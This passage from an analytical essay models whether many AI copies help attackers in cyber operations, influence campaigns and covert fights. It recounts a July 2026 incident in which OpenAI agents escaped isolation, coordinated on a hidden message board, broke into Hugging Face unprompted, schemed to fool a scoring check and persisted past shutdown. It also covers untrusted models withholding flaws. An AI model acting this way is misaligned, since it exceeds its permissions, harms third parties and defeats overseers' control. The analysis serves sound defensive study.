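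Most of the delay comes from checking reports. Daniel Stenberg leads the development of curl, a data-transfer tool with billions of installations. He writes in *High volume AI vulnerability reports* (2026) that each report takes hours or days to assess, but the fix is usually quick once he has confirmed the flaw. OpenSSL, which provides encryption for much of the internet, received just over 400 reports in a year and published 43 flaws as a result, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *AI is Finding More Vulnerabilities But Open Source Needs More People*.

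More copies could help if they also checked the bug reports. *Maintainers don't need more AI bug reports. They need fixes* (Wolf and Cochran, 2026) describes a pilot in which GitHub and Microsoft reduced thousands of raw AI findings to 99 checked reports for six projects. Writing the patches is harder to hand over to them. According to *Half of the AI patches don't work with Keith Hoodlet* (Bressers, 2026), Keith Hoodlet and his colleagues tested AI-written patches for security flaws and found that about half didn't work.

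Companies that fix their own code can patch faster than open-source projects. Anthropic reports that customers patched more than 2,100 flaws with one of its tools in three weeks. Open-source projects are slower partly because few people maintain them, which more funding could change.

### Do both sides find the same flaws?

Garfinkel and Dafoe assume at first that the two sides find flaws independently. They add that automated tools might produce more overlap than human searchers do, which would favour the defender. If each side finds five out of ten flaws, the attacker would expect to have 2.5 zero-days if the searches are independent, but none if both sides find the same five.

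Linus Torvalds, the creator of Linux, complained in May 2026 that researchers with the same AI tools were flooding its security mailing list with reports of the same flaws, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *How Coalitions Are Rallying to Secure Open Source for the AI Era*. Stenberg sees the same problem at curl. Yet Garrity found only 2 duplicates among the 2,736 entries in Anthropic's ledger, along with 18 flaws that developers had patched before Anthropic reported them. The ledger may understate the overlap, because most of the findings had not reached the developers who would recognise a duplicate.

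None of these figures measures how many of the flaws known to an attacker the defender has already found, since attackers don't publish lists of them. When both sides find the same flaw, the patch protects only users who have installed it. If the patch takes eight weeks to arrive, an attacker with the same tools as the defender has most of that time to exploit the flaw.

### More computing power, but weaker models

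An attacker made of copies would probably have less computing power than the rest of the world. By Epoch AI's estimate for 2025, if the attacker controlled the machines of OpenAI, Anthropic or xAI, others would still hold at least 70 percent of the world's AI computing power. But most of that hardware is busy with other work, and its owners would have to agree to use it for defence. Lohn's *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025) lists the greater number of defenders as an advantage of defence. It also lists advantages for the attacker, including the freedom to choose whom to strike and when, and the defenders' heavier bureaucracy.

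Garfinkel and Dafoe treat everyone who wants to fix a program as a single defender. That is reasonable for widely used software, because one fix can protect every user. But defenders who put in much more effort than the attacker can still miss flaws. Suppose a program has 1,000 flaws, and the attacker's effort is 100 while the defenders' is 900. The attacker then expects to find ten zero-days. If both sides double their effort, the attacker expects to find none.

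Defenders might also be unable to trust the best models. If the attacker consists of copies of the strongest model, it is risky to ask other copies to look for flaws. People can check a reported flaw by reproducing it, but they can't easily tell whether the model has withheld a better one. Defenders might therefore rely on weaker models that they trust.

Suppose a system has ten flaws and the defender's model can find only seven of them. With equal effort on both sides, the attacker's expected zero-days rise to 2.5 at an effort of 5 and fall to 2.1 at 7, as before, but then rise to 3 at an effort of 10 and stay there (own derivation). Once the defender's weaker model has found all seven, running more copies of it doesn't help.

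Firefox may be a real example. If Mozilla had used only Opus 4.6 and stopped at 22 flaws, an attacker with Mythos Preview could have found the other 271. But Mozilla doesn't say whether the two searches were equally thorough, and more copies of the older model might have found many of the same flaws. Schneier (2026), in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, flatly denies that Mythos is better than other models at finding flaws and objects that Anthropic won't release details. Anthropic says that publicly available models can find many flaws, though not the most sophisticated ones. If Schneier is right, the defender would lose much less by relying on trusted models.

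### When delay matters more than numbers

A defender with more copies can still lose if it starts too late. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein, two philosophers, study this in a draft on what they call the polarity problem, the question of whether one superintelligent AI system would eliminate its rivals or several would coexist. In their basic model, the leading system needs a time AT to prepare and carry out an attack. Its rival starts a time LT later and needs a time DT to prepare a defence. The attack succeeds if

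$$AT<LT+DT$$

The number of copies matters only if it changes one of these times. With an average lag of 60 days, attack time of 6 and defence time of 3, the attack is almost certain to succeed. With a lag of 15 days, an attack time of 30 and a defence time of 3, its chance is only about 0.3 percent. (The draft gives no units; days are assumed here.)

The attack on 50 servers described earlier takes 5,000 hours of work, which 100 copies can finish in 50 hours. If the defender starts 20 hours late and then needs 5 hours, the attacker must finish in less than 25 hours and so needs more than 200 copies. If the defender detects the attack sooner and starts only 5 hours late, the attacker has 10 hours and needs more than 500 copies. If the attack also includes a 12-hour wait for an employee to open an email, no number of copies can finish it within those 10 hours (own derivation).

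An attacker with several opponents must eventually beat each of them, and may have to divide its resources among them. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein therefore expect more rivals to make an attack less attractive. They designed the model for conflicts between AI systems, in which one successful attack permanently disables the loser. They think an attempt to disempower humanity would be more like a conventional war, which the model doesn't fit well.

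Lohn (2026), in *Defending Against Intelligent Attackers at Large Scales*, compares speed and numbers more directly. He models a system protected by n layers of defence, such as passwords, firewalls and restricted permissions. If each layer fails with probability p and the attackers make N independent attempts, the chance that at least one gets through is

$$1-(1-p^n)^N$$

Ten layers that each fail 43 percent of the time keep the chance that at least one of 5 attempts gets through them all at about 0.1 percent. Against 5 million attempts, 27 layers are enough to keep it that low. This calculation understates the risk if one stolen password opens several layers at once, and overstates it if the copies all make the same mistakes, because their attempts then aren't independent.

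In a second version, the layers only slow attackers while the defender tries to detect them. The chance that one attack gets through undetected is e^(−λτn), where τ is the time needed to pass a layer and λ is the defender's rate of detection. With ten layers and λτ = 1, the chance is about 1 in 22,000. If the attacker becomes twice as fast and the defender doesn't, it rises to 1 in 148, which helps the attacker about as much as making 148 times as many attempts. If both sides double their speed, the chance per attempt stays the same, but the attacker can make more attempts in the same period.

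Lohn doubts that AI will speed up every part of an attack, since network scans already run automatically and connection speed limits how fast files can be copied. Attackers also often move slowly to avoid setting off alarms. Defenders can slow them further by limiting transfers, locking accounts after failed logins or requiring a person to approve risky actions.

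## Do more copies win in cyber operations?

An attacker with more copies is more likely to find a way into a computer system, but each extra copy raises the chance by less than the one before. Adding copies doesn't help against a system that the model has no way of breaking into. Lanchester's equations describe this poorly, because breaking in is more like searching than fighting. The best evidence so far is the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, which involved about 700 AI agents. A few agents made the important discoveries, and hundreds of others were using them within hours.

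### Which of Lanchester's assumptions fail

Unlike an enemy soldier, a server that rejects a wrong password doesn't harm the copy that sent it, so the copy can try again or try another server. The defender can block the copy's account or network address, but the attacker can often get a new one. The attacker's losses are close to zero unless the defender can reach the machines that run the copies.

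Under the square law, an army also has to wear down the whole enemy force. An attacker who wants one file from a company with 5,000 computers may need to get into only one of them. The other 4,999 don't protect the file unless they help detect the intruder. A larger defender can be easier to break into, because it has more computers to keep updated and more employees who might make a mistake.

Unlike a bullet, a stolen password can be reused until its owner changes it, and a thousand copies can use it at the same time. One copy's discovery can therefore make all the others more effective within minutes, whereas the attackers' effectiveness, a, is constant in Lanchester's equations.

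The equations still suit some attacks, such as an attempt to shut down a network. The attacker may then have to disable every server, just as the 100 copies in the earlier example had to disable all 50. For theft, spying or getting a first foothold, a model of repeated attempts fits better.

### The chance of at least one success

Suppose each of A copies makes one attempt to break in, each attempt succeeds with probability p, and the attempts are independent. All of them fail with probability (1 − p)^A, so the chance of at least one success is

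$$P=1-(1-p)^A$$

Lohn's formula for layered defences has the same form, with the chance of passing every layer in place of p. If that chance is 0.01, 100 attempts give a 63 percent chance of success and 700 give 99.9 percent. The first 100 copies add 63 percentage points, the next 100 add 23, and the last 100 of the 700 add about 0.15.

The number of defenders doesn't appear in the formula. A defender can only reduce p, for example by fixing flaws or adding another layer of protection. When p is small, P is close to 1 − e^(−pA), so the result depends on p times A (own derivation). A copy that is twice as likely to succeed is worth two copies, as in the linear law. For a 90 percent chance of success, the attacker needs about 230 copies if p is 0.01 and about 23,000 if p is 0.0001.

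An attacker with very many copies can overcome much of this kind of protection. To keep the chance that any of a million attempts succeeds below 1 percent, the defender has to reduce p to about one in a hundred million.

### Targets that resist every copy

So far the formula assumes that every target can be broken into with enough attempts. Suppose instead that a share c of targets resists every copy, while the rest are as vulnerable as before. For a target chosen at random, the chance of success is

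$$P=(1-c)\left[1-(1-p)^A\right]$$

It can never exceed 1 − c. OpenAI's technical report on the Hugging Face incident (August 2026) gives a figure that is almost a measurement of c. The figure comes from ExploitGym, a set of 898 test tasks in which an agent has to break into a program through one specified flaw. After many attempts, 198 of the tasks (22 percent) had not been solved by any model that OpenAI tested.

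| Copies, with p = 0.01 | No target resists (c = 0) | 22% resist | 50% resist |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10% | 7% | 5% |
| 100 | 63% | 49% | 32% |
| 700 | 99.9% | 78% | 50% |
| 10,000 | Nearly 100% | 78% | 50% |

The 22 percent is not purely a measure of what the models can't do. ExploitGym's developers estimate that 30 to 40 percent of the tasks are impossible to solve in the intended way, so many of the 198 would probably resist any attacker. (Their estimate is higher than 22 percent, so either it is too high or models got some of the answers by another route.)

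Copies of one model make c large because they share errors and so fail on the same targets. If ten different attackers each fail on half of all targets, independently of one another, only about one target in a thousand resists all ten. If ten copies of one model always fail on the same half, that half remains safe. Real copies fall somewhere in between because they try different things by chance.

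A run of failures is therefore evidence that the target resists every copy. With c = 0.22 and p = 0.01, the probability of this rises from 22 percent to 44 percent after 100 failed attempts and to 85 percent after 300 (own derivation). At that point, the attacker would do better to try a different model, method or target.

The ceiling matters much less to an attacker who can choose among many targets. Suppose 90 percent of targets resist every copy. If 15,000 copies all attack one target, their chance of success is 10 percent. If they split into groups of 300 and attack 50 unrelated targets, the chance of getting into at least one is about 99 percent (own derivation). A criminal looking for any victim can use extra copies this way. For an attacker that needs several particular systems, each additional system lowers the chance of success. Even if only 22 percent of targets resist, the chance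 that five particular systems are all vulnerable is 29 percent.

Failed attempts can also give the attacker away. *A Novel Model of Cyber Combat* (2024) presents a computer model that CNA, an American research organisation, built with US Navy funding. A CNA article about the model (2024) reports that the cumulative chance of detection kept rising even for highly skilled intruders, and that one detection was enough for them to lose. The article suggests that an intruder may do better to achieve what it can quickly and then leave.

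Suppose each attempt has a 1 percent chance of getting in and a 5 percent chance of setting off an alarm that ends the whole attack. If the copies try one after another, their chance of success can't exceed 1/(1 + 5), or about 17 percent, however many there are. If 100 copies try at the same moment and achieve their aim before anyone can respond, the chance is 63 percent again (own derivation). So having many copies can help an attacker finish before the defender reacts, if the rest of the operation is also quick.

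### Attacks that spread by themselves

Malware (hostile software) can copy itself between machines, so the number of infected machines may have little to do with the number of attackers. *Lanchester for cyber* (Schramm and Gaver, 2013) studies a military force that is under fire while malware spreads through its network. It combines Lanchester's equations with the equations epidemiologists use for infectious diseases, and derives a rule for when an analyst has to model the spread explicitly.

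A minimal model of this kind shows how the two parts interact (own derivation). Suppose I of the D defending units have infected computers and can't fight. Each infected unit infects each working one at a rate k, and technicians repair infected units at a rate ρ. If the attackers fire only at working units, then

$$\frac{dA}{dt}=-b(D-I),\qquad \frac{dD}{dt}=-aA,\qquad \frac{dI}{dt}=kI(D-I)-\rho I$$

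The malware spreads if kD is larger than ρ, that is, if an infected unit at first infects more than one other on average before it is repaired. With 1,000 units, k = 0.001 and ρ = 0.2 per hour, each infected unit at first infects about one other an hour and stays infected for five hours on average. Without shooting, the number of infected units levels off at 800. The 200 that still work have a twenty-fifth of the original strength under the square law.

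The number of starting points makes little difference here. If the malware starts on one unit, it reaches 400 units after about 8.4 hours. If 100 copies each infect a different unit at the start, it takes about 2.4 hours. Starting with 100 times as many copies therefore saves about six hours, and the infection settles at the same level either way.

If technicians repair infected units within half an hour on average, the malware causes at most one new infection for every two repairs and dies out. One hundred initial infections then lead to fewer than 200 in total, and doubling the initial infections roughly doubles the total. More copies therefore help mainly when the malware spreads poorly.

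Analysts can skip the spreading stage if it is very fast compared with the fighting. *Modeling the Effects of Cyber Operations on Kinetic Battles* (Yildiz, 2014), a master's thesis that Gaver co-advised, includes a model in which a side's fighting ability changes instantly. Under the square law, for example, 800 attackers would lose to 1,000 equally effective defenders. But if malware disables 300 of the defenders just before the battle, the attackers win with about 387 survivors.

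Malware that starts small can reach many systems. According to SC Media's *AI agents breach production systems, spread malware in major exploits*, self-spreading malware compromised more than 170 packages of shared code in one wave in 2026. People had downloaded those packages over 518 million times. In a separate incident, one agent running Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package that ran on 15 real systems in about an hour.

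An AI model can't spread as easily as ordinary malware, because its weights are large files and running them at a useful speed takes AI chips, which most infected computers lack. A few copies in a data centre could still write and direct malware that runs almost anywhere.

### Tests on simulated networks

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, has measured how often a single agent can take over a simulated company network. The test, called "The Last Ones", has 32 steps, from exploring the network to controlling all of it. AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that in April 2026 Mythos Preview became the first model to finish the test, doing so in 3 of 10 runs. It completed 22 steps on average. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16 and never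 finished.

A month later, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that a newer version of Mythos Preview had finished in 6 of 10 runs, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in 3 of 10. With ten runs each, luck could explain the difference. Results on a second simulated network, "Cooling Tower", which includes industrial control systems, are stronger evidence of progress. The earlier version of Mythos Preview could not complete it, but the newer one completed it in 3 of 10 attempts.

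If each run has a 30 percent chance of success and the runs are independent, ten copies have a 97 percent chance that at least one will finish. At 60 percent, three copies have a 94 percent chance. It is harder to say whether more copies of Opus 4.6 would eventually have finished, because a model with a 10 percent chance per run would still fail ten times in a row about a third of the time.

AISI also found that models completed more steps of "The Last Ones" when they could use more tokens, up to the limit of 100 million, and it expects further gains beyond that. Newer models benefited most. In a separate set of shorter tasks, AISI normally limits each attempt to 2.5 million tokens. With that limit, GPT-5.5 always solved five of the six tasks that would take an expert more than eight hours, and it always solved the sixth once AISI removed the limit.

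An attacker with a fixed amount of compute can therefore run many short attempts or a few long ones. If a task always takes more tokens than a short attempt allows, more short attempts won't help, but one long attempt might solve it. AISI didn't compare, for example, ten runs of 10 million tokens with one of 100 million, so its results don't show which division is best. Compute would hardly restrict a large attacker. Ten runs of 100 million tokens use a billion tokens, about a ten-thousandth of the lowest estimate for what OpenAI's chips could produce with GPT-5 in a day.

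The simulated networks are easier targets than well-protected real ones. The agent starts with access to the network, so the test leaves out the first break-in. No defenders respond, the network lacks common security tools, and actions that would set off an alarm carry no penalty. These omissions could greatly change the results. If each of the 32 steps had a 5 percent chance of causing an alarm that ended the attack, only 19 percent of runs would escape detection, and a 60 percent success rate would fall to about 12 percent (own derivation). AISI said in May that it was adding active defences to its tests.

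Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) notes that sceptics accuse Anthropic of exaggerating Mythos's abilities, partly because GPT-5.5 does about as well on a range of cyber tests. AISI's results for the earlier version of Mythos Preview support that comparison. But if two companies' models are equally good, more attackers could have access to this level of skill.

### The attack on Hugging Face

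In July 2026 a large group of OpenAI's AI agents attacked Hugging Face, a defended company that hosts AI models and datasets, without anyone telling them to. OpenAI was testing the agents' cyber skills with ExploitGym. The fullest account of the attack is *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. They examined about 1,300 transcripts of the agents' actions and reasoning, along with more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had sent each other.

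OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents and meant to keep them isolated from each other and from the internet. Some found they could leave messages in a shared internal service. Over five days about 1,200 agents used it as a message board, and about 700 joined the attack. (Qubit's *A bíró, aki ott sem volt* (2026), a later Hungarian account, gives the number as 688.) About 95 percent were copies of a research model that OpenAI had trained to be highly persistent, and the rest were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol.

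The impossible tasks were a major cause of the attack. Of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board, 93 percent were among the 198 that no model had ever solved. The agents soon worked out how to produce the correct answer to any task without solving it. But they had read the ExploitGym paper and concluded that a scoring program would check their records and reject such answers. They looked for ways to deceive this program, and attacked Hugging Face mainly hoping to learn how the program worked. OpenAI ran no such check, so the agents could have submitted the answers they already had.

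The tasks had a high c in the earlier formula, and the agents responded by changing targets. A defender can't assume that copies will stop when a system resists them, because they may attack a supplier or a shared service instead.

### What the number of agents added

The repeated-attempts model explains much of what happened. On 10 July one agent found working Hugging Face passwords or similar credentials on the internet and posted them on the message board. Early the next morning the same agent found a way to get data from the company's servers. Another agent reproduced the method and shared it, and hundreds of agents dropped other projects to join in. About eleven hours after the first success, a third agent ran its own commands on one of the servers.

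Nobody has estimated how likely any one agent was to make these discoveries. If each had a 1 in 1,000 chance of finding working credentials, at least one of 50 agents would succeed about 5 percent of the time, and at least one of 1,200 agents about 70 percent of the time. Once one agent had succeeded, the others could use what it found without repeating the search.

According to OpenAI, the agents then went from running commands in one place to administrator-level access to several groups of machines in less than 13 hours. They ran commands on 41 servers in all. Many specialised in one part of the attack, and a few coordinators assigned work to the rest. There was no comparison group, so it is unclear how long 70 or seven agents would have taken. OpenAI attributes the main confirmed chain of break-ins to "an instance" of the research model, although its timeline includes several agents that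 reproduced or extended individual steps.

Some experiments did require a group. An agent could risk failing its own task, or leave a program behind to report what happened after it shut down, so that others could learn from it. Wijk and colleagues think the group reached several goals that a single agent of similar ability probably could not have reached, even with a long run, but they find it hard to tell how much of the coordination helped and how much was a distraction. They also relied on AI agents to read most of the transcripts, and warn that those agents may have overstated how impressive the group was.

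The size of the group caused problems too. Agents duplicated each other's work, overwrote shared files and sometimes impersonated each other by accident. One agent gave the others about 40 seconds to object to a risky plan and went ahead when nobody answered. Before the main attack, on 4 July, agents sent so much traffic to the shared service that it crashed, which led OpenAI to investigate. More copies can therefore make an attack easier to detect.

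They also shared a mistake. Hundreds of agents spent days trying to deceive a check that did not exist, so running more of them mostly meant more work on the wrong problem. Understanding AI warns that large groups of agents may be prone to groupthink. The shared weights may have contributed, but the agents had also read the same paper and each other's messages, so a mixture of models might have made the same mistake. The agents broke into Hugging Face but found nothing there that helped them deceive the scoring program, and as far as the investigators could tell, they did not achieve their goal.

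### What stopped the agents

The attack lost most of its force at about 01:30 UTC on 12 July, when a large share of the agents stopped running at once, including all eleven that Wijk and colleagues identified as the most important coordinators. The investigators don't know why, but they think an outside process probably shut the agents down. This looks like a common-mode failure, and having several hundred agents gave no protection against it.

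Hugging Face locked out the remaining agents on 13 July, partly by cancelling the credentials they were using. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) says the company first noticed the intrusion with the help of AI, then used AI agents to analyse more than 17,000 recorded events within hours. The defenders' use of AI may have mattered more than how many people they had.

OpenAI could have stopped the agents earlier. A monitoring tool raised an alarm on 27 June, but the staff on duty advised that there was no need to stop the test. After the crash on 4 July, OpenAI replaced the shared service, erasing the agents' messages, and resumed testing on 7 July. By 8 July, agents had built a new message board. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company missed or failed to act on several warning signs.

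On 19 July, after the 12 July shutdown, agents running a different OpenAI model found keys and code that earlier agents had left behind and used them to regain administrator access to the shared service. This is a real case of new copies continuing from the notes of deleted ones. An alert that day led OpenAI to stop the tests, and on 20 July it linked its agents to the attack on Hugging Face. By 23 July it had locked away the weights of the research model and related models, except for one little-used version that it found and shut down on 29 July.

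People disagree about how alarming the incident was. Qubit blames human design errors, overeager agents and a shared false belief more than any machine conspiracy. One of the METR and Redwood investigators, writing on the blog Planned Obsolescence, calls it a major warning shot that might be the last. Both readings are reasonable, because the agents weren't trying to seize power, but they organised themselves without instructions and continued the attack after recognising that it was outside their task.

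OpenAI concludes that defenders need several independent controls, so that an attacker has to defeat all of them. Lohn models this kind of layered defence, which is weaker if the layers share a flaw. In July, many of the agents' routes ran through the same internal service.

Defenders who control the copies can also reduce the number that take part in an attack. In preliminary experiments after the incident, OpenAI found that the instructions and software it uses for its public products could make a model more than 100 times less likely to attack systems outside its task. If the same had been true of the 1,200 agents on the message board, about 12 would have taken part. If each had a 1 in 1,000 chance of finding working credentials, the chance that at least one would succeed would have been about 1 percent instead of 70 percent.

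## Do numbers help in influence campaigns and covert operations?

Extra copies help an influence campaign until it has reached most of the people who will listen, and add little after that. In a covert operation, they can hurt the attacker, because each copy adds to the chance that somebody notices one, and that may expose them all. A large numerical advantage is therefore worth much less in either case than under Lanchester's square law.

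### Competing for an audience

An influence campaign tries to change what people believe or do. It doesn't destroy anything. People who change their minds can change them back, and a campaign gains nothing by persuading someone who already agrees.

In 1957 George Kimball, an American operations researcher, applied Lanchester's equations to advertisers competing for customers. In the standard version of this model, x is the share of the audience that favours the attacker:

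$$\frac{dx}{dt}=aA(1-x)-bDx$$

The attacker's A copies win over people who favour the defender, and the defender's D copies win them back. Here a and b are the fraction of the other side's supporters that one copy wins over per unit of time. The share stops changing when the two flows are equal, which happens at

$$x=\frac{aA}{aA+bD}$$

If all copies are equally persuasive, an attacker with ten times as many as the defender ends up with 91 percent of the audience, and one with a hundred times as many gets 99 percent. Under the square law, an attacker with a ten-to-one advantage would destroy the defender with almost no losses of its own, but here the defender keeps 9 percent of the audience for as long as it keeps campaigning. As in the linear law, a copy that is twice as persuasive has the same effect as two copies.

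The model assumes that everyone is equally open to both sides, that messages reach people at random, and that a message works just as well when there are a million others like it. None of these assumptions is quite true, because many people hold firm views or follow only a few sources, and they stop reading when there is too much to read.

The size of the audience also limits how many people a campaign can reach. Suppose each copy contacts 1,000 people at random in an audience of one million. A thousand copies reach about 63 percent of the audience at least once, 2,000 reach 86 percent and 5,000 reach more than 99 percent (own derivation). A campaign that already reaches nearly everyone can do better only by making its messages more persuasive or by repeating them.

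### Why AI persuades better than experts

The best evidence on how persuasive a single copy can be comes from *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), which compared AI systems with human persuaders in nearly 19,000 text conversations. In most of the experiments, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it with a person or an AI, and then rated their agreement again. A control group chatted about something neutral instead.

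The strongest human persuaders were debaters who had reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition. They helped choose the topics, researched them for about eight hours and could earn cash prizes. The researchers later gave 43 of them about eight hours of coaching, in which they could practise against the AI and see what it would have written in their place.

| Persuader | Words per reply | Seconds per reply | Shift in agreement, compared with the control group |
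|---|---|---|---|
| Elite debaters | 54 | 95 | 8.3 points |
| Coached elite debaters | 59 | 110 | 9.7 points |
| AI limited to human speed and length | 55 | 92 | About 9.7 points |
| AI without limits | 294 | Less than 1 | About 14 points |

The AI lost its whole advantage over the coached debaters when it had to write as slowly and briefly as they did. Hackenburg and colleagues think it normally wins by giving people more information. It made about 37 checkable factual claims per conversation without these limits and about 12 with them. Across groups, the number of claims predicted persuasion very well, and better than the number of accurate claims did.

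This explanation doesn't fit perfectly. The reported increase of 1.6 claims, or 54 percent, implies that the coached debaters made only about five claims per conversation. The limited AI made more than twice as many and was no more persuasive, so something besides the number of claims must have helped the debaters.

The experiment tested the effect of one copy writing more and didn't test adding copies. A typical conversation with the unlimited AI had six or seven replies, totaling about 1,900 words. Reading them at 240 words a minute takes eight minutes, more than half of the typical 14-minute conversation. One copy already takes up most of a person's attention, so a second copy writing to the same person at the same time could add little.

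More copies can talk to more people, though. One million copies, each holding one 14-minute conversation after another, could hold about 103 million a day (own derivation), enough to talk to every adult in Britain in about 13 hours. The campaign would run out of willing listeners long before it ran out of copies, since few people will spend 14 minutes discussing policy with a stranger unless someone pays them. Hackenburg and colleagues similarly note that exposure varies far more than the persuasiveness of each message, so exposure may matter more for mass persuasion. Platforms that verify their users can also keep copies from reaching people.

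The effects mostly faded as well. When the researchers contacted 2,782 participants again after five to ten months, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 to indistinguishable from zero. If the AI's effect shrank by a constant proportion each month over ten months, it halved about every three and a half months (own derivation). A campaign would have to keep returning to the same people to preserve its gains. An attacker with many AI copies could do this, but only if people kept agreeing to talk.

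A final experiment measured donations instead of opinions. Participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to the charity Save the Children. Compared with a neutral chat, talking to professional canvassers raised the average donation by 6.6 pence, and talking to an AI raised it by 21.3 pence. About four and a half months later, neither type of conversation had a detectable effect on a new donation decision. An effect that may not last can still be enough for a campaign that needs people to act once, on a particular day, but not for one that needs lasting support.

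### Campaigns with many accounts

Adding accounts to an influence campaign may have little effect if they don't reach new people. The Internet Research Agency, a Russian organisation, ran a large network of fake Twitter accounts around the 2016 US election. *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy* (Schroeder, Cha and colleagues, 2025) reports that 1 percent of users saw 70 percent of the agency's content, and that the operation had no detectable effect on opinions or turnout. Christopher Bail and colleagues published a similar finding in 2020, based on a late 2017 survey of about 1,200 American Twitter users. Interacting with the agency's accounts made no substantial difference to any of six political attitudes and behaviours, perhaps because the people who interacted with them already held strong views.

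This is good evidence that a large volume of posts can achieve little, but it isn't a test of AI copies. People wrote the Russian posts and could not hold a tailored conversation with every reader. Studies like this could also miss small effects, or effects on things they didn't measure. Schroeder and colleagues point out that the agency also wanted to spread uncertainty and distrust.

They argue that AI could remove the limits on cost and speed that held such operations back. They define a malicious swarm as a group of AI agents that keep lasting identities, pursue a shared goal, adapt to people's reactions, need little supervision and can work on several platforms. Two of a swarm's possible advantages depend directly on having many copies.

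One way numbers can help is by creating a false consensus. People often adjust their opinions to what others seem to think, and a single account can't look like a majority, however well written its posts are. If several apparently independent people agree, each one makes the others more convincing. The effect of copies could then grow faster than their number, at least until readers believe that most people agree. Schroeder and colleagues say this may happen under the wrong conditions, but they don't estimate how many accounts it would take.

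The other is testing. A swarm could try many versions of a message, see which ones people respond to, and share the best with all its members. More copies would then produce better messages as well as more of them. The gain has a limit, because testing a million versions instead of a thousand helps only if the best of the million is much better.

Very large numbers could also weaken the campaign. Schroeder and colleagues expect people to respond to a flood of AI-written posts by trusting strangers less, moving to private groups or relying on established news outlets. In Kimball's model, a would then fall as A rises. If a fell in proportion to 1/A, extra copies would add nothing, and if it fell faster, they would reduce the attacker's share. An attacker who only wants people to stop trusting each other might still welcome the loss of trust.

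The defender could run copies of its own, but Schroeder and colleagues doubt that the contest would be even. Honest campaigners can't pretend to be a crowd, and platforms often reward outrage more than careful argument. In Kimball's terms, b may be lower than a even if both sides' models are equally good.

### Hidden fighters against visible ones

A covert operation depends on the defender not knowing where the attackers are. *A Lanchester Model of Guerrilla Warfare* (Deitchman, 1962) uses a version of Lanchester's equations for such fights to study guerrillas who attack regular troops. *Winning Probability in an Ambush Engagement* (Kisi and Hirose, 1966) describes the same situation, in which guerrillas wait in ambush and fire at troops in full view, while the troops can only fire back at the area where they think the guerrillas are.

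With A hidden attackers and D visible defenders, the losses are

$$\frac{dA}{dt}=-bAD,\qquad \frac{dD}{dt}=-aA$$

The attackers aim, so a is the number of defenders that each one hits per unit of time. The defenders don't, so b is the fraction of the hidden force that each of them hits per unit of time. Dividing one equation by the other and integrating gives

$$\frac{dA}{dD}=\frac{bD}{a}\quad\Rightarrow\quad aA-\frac{b}{2}D^2=\text{constant}$$

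The hidden side's strength is aA, which grows in proportion to its numbers, and the visible side's is bD²/2, which grows with the square of its numbers. As under the original laws, extra hidden fighters give the visible side's blind fire more to hit, while extra defenders spread the hidden side's aimed fire over more targets.

For example, suppose 100 guerrillas ambush 400 soldiers. Each guerrilla hits one soldier every 100 minutes on average, so a is 0.01 per minute. Each soldier's blind fire has a 1 in 100,000 chance per minute of hitting any particular guerrilla, so b is 0.00001. The guerrillas' strength is 0.01 × 100, or 1, and the soldiers' is 0.00001 × 400²/2, or 0.8. The guerrillas kill all 400 soldiers and have 20 fighters left. If both sides had fought in the open and each soldier and guerrilla had hit one enemy every 100 minutes on average, the soldiers would have won with about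 387 left.

The advantage of hiding shrinks as the battle gets larger (own derivation):

| Visible defenders | Hidden attackers needed to match them | Defenders per attacker |
|---|---|---|
| 200 | 20 | 10 |
| 400 | 80 | 5 |
| 800 | 320 | 2.5 |

Each time the defenders double their numbers, the hidden side needs four times as many fighters to stay evenly matched. A large force also gets less protection than a small one from hiding in the same area. If 1,000 guerrillas occupied the ground in this example, a soldier firing blindly would hit one every 100 minutes, as often as a guerrilla taking aim hits a soldier.

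Deitchman concludes that guerrillas can defeat defenders who have more troops and better weapons. The defenders can still win by choosing suitable weapons, tactics and group sizes for each fight. But he thinks they would find it extremely difficult to succeed without the very large numerical superiority that winning governments have had in such wars.

Copies hidden in a computer network resemble Deitchman's guerrillas in that they can see their targets but defenders can't see them. The defenders fit Deitchman's model less well. A thousand of them don't automatically search a network a thousand times as well as one, and a server under attack may not be running any search for the copies. The model is more useful for showing how much defenders gain by locating the copies.

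### When intelligence decides the outcome

In military writing, intelligence means information about the enemy. Kress and Szechtman (2009), in *Why Defeating Insurgencies Is Hard*, study a government that faces a small armed group scattered through the general population. A simplified equation shows why information matters so much in that case. Suppose a share μ of the government's strikes follows good intelligence, and the rest hit someone at random in a population of P people. If each of D government units makes b strikes per unit of time, the group loses members at this rate:

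$$\frac{dA}{dt}=-bD\left[\mu+(1-\mu)\frac{A}{P}\right]$$

With perfect intelligence, μ is 1 and this is aimed fire. With none, μ is 0 and it is Deitchman's blind fire.

Suppose 1,000 insurgents hide among one million people. Without intelligence, only one government strike in 1,000 hits an insurgent. If good intelligence guides just 5 percent of strikes, about 51 in 1,000 hit one, which helps the government as much as multiplying its forces by 51.

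The other 949 strikes hit bystanders, which may drive people to join the insurgents. In this example, the group grows if more than about one in 19 of those strikes produces a new recruit (own derivation). More government units would then make matters worse, because they would create recruits faster than they removed insurgents. INFORMS's *Mathematical Model Shows Why Defeating Insurgent Groups Like Taliban is So Difficult* (2009), a summary by the journal's publisher, reports that even with good intelligence, the government may only be able to contain an insurgency, not defeat it.

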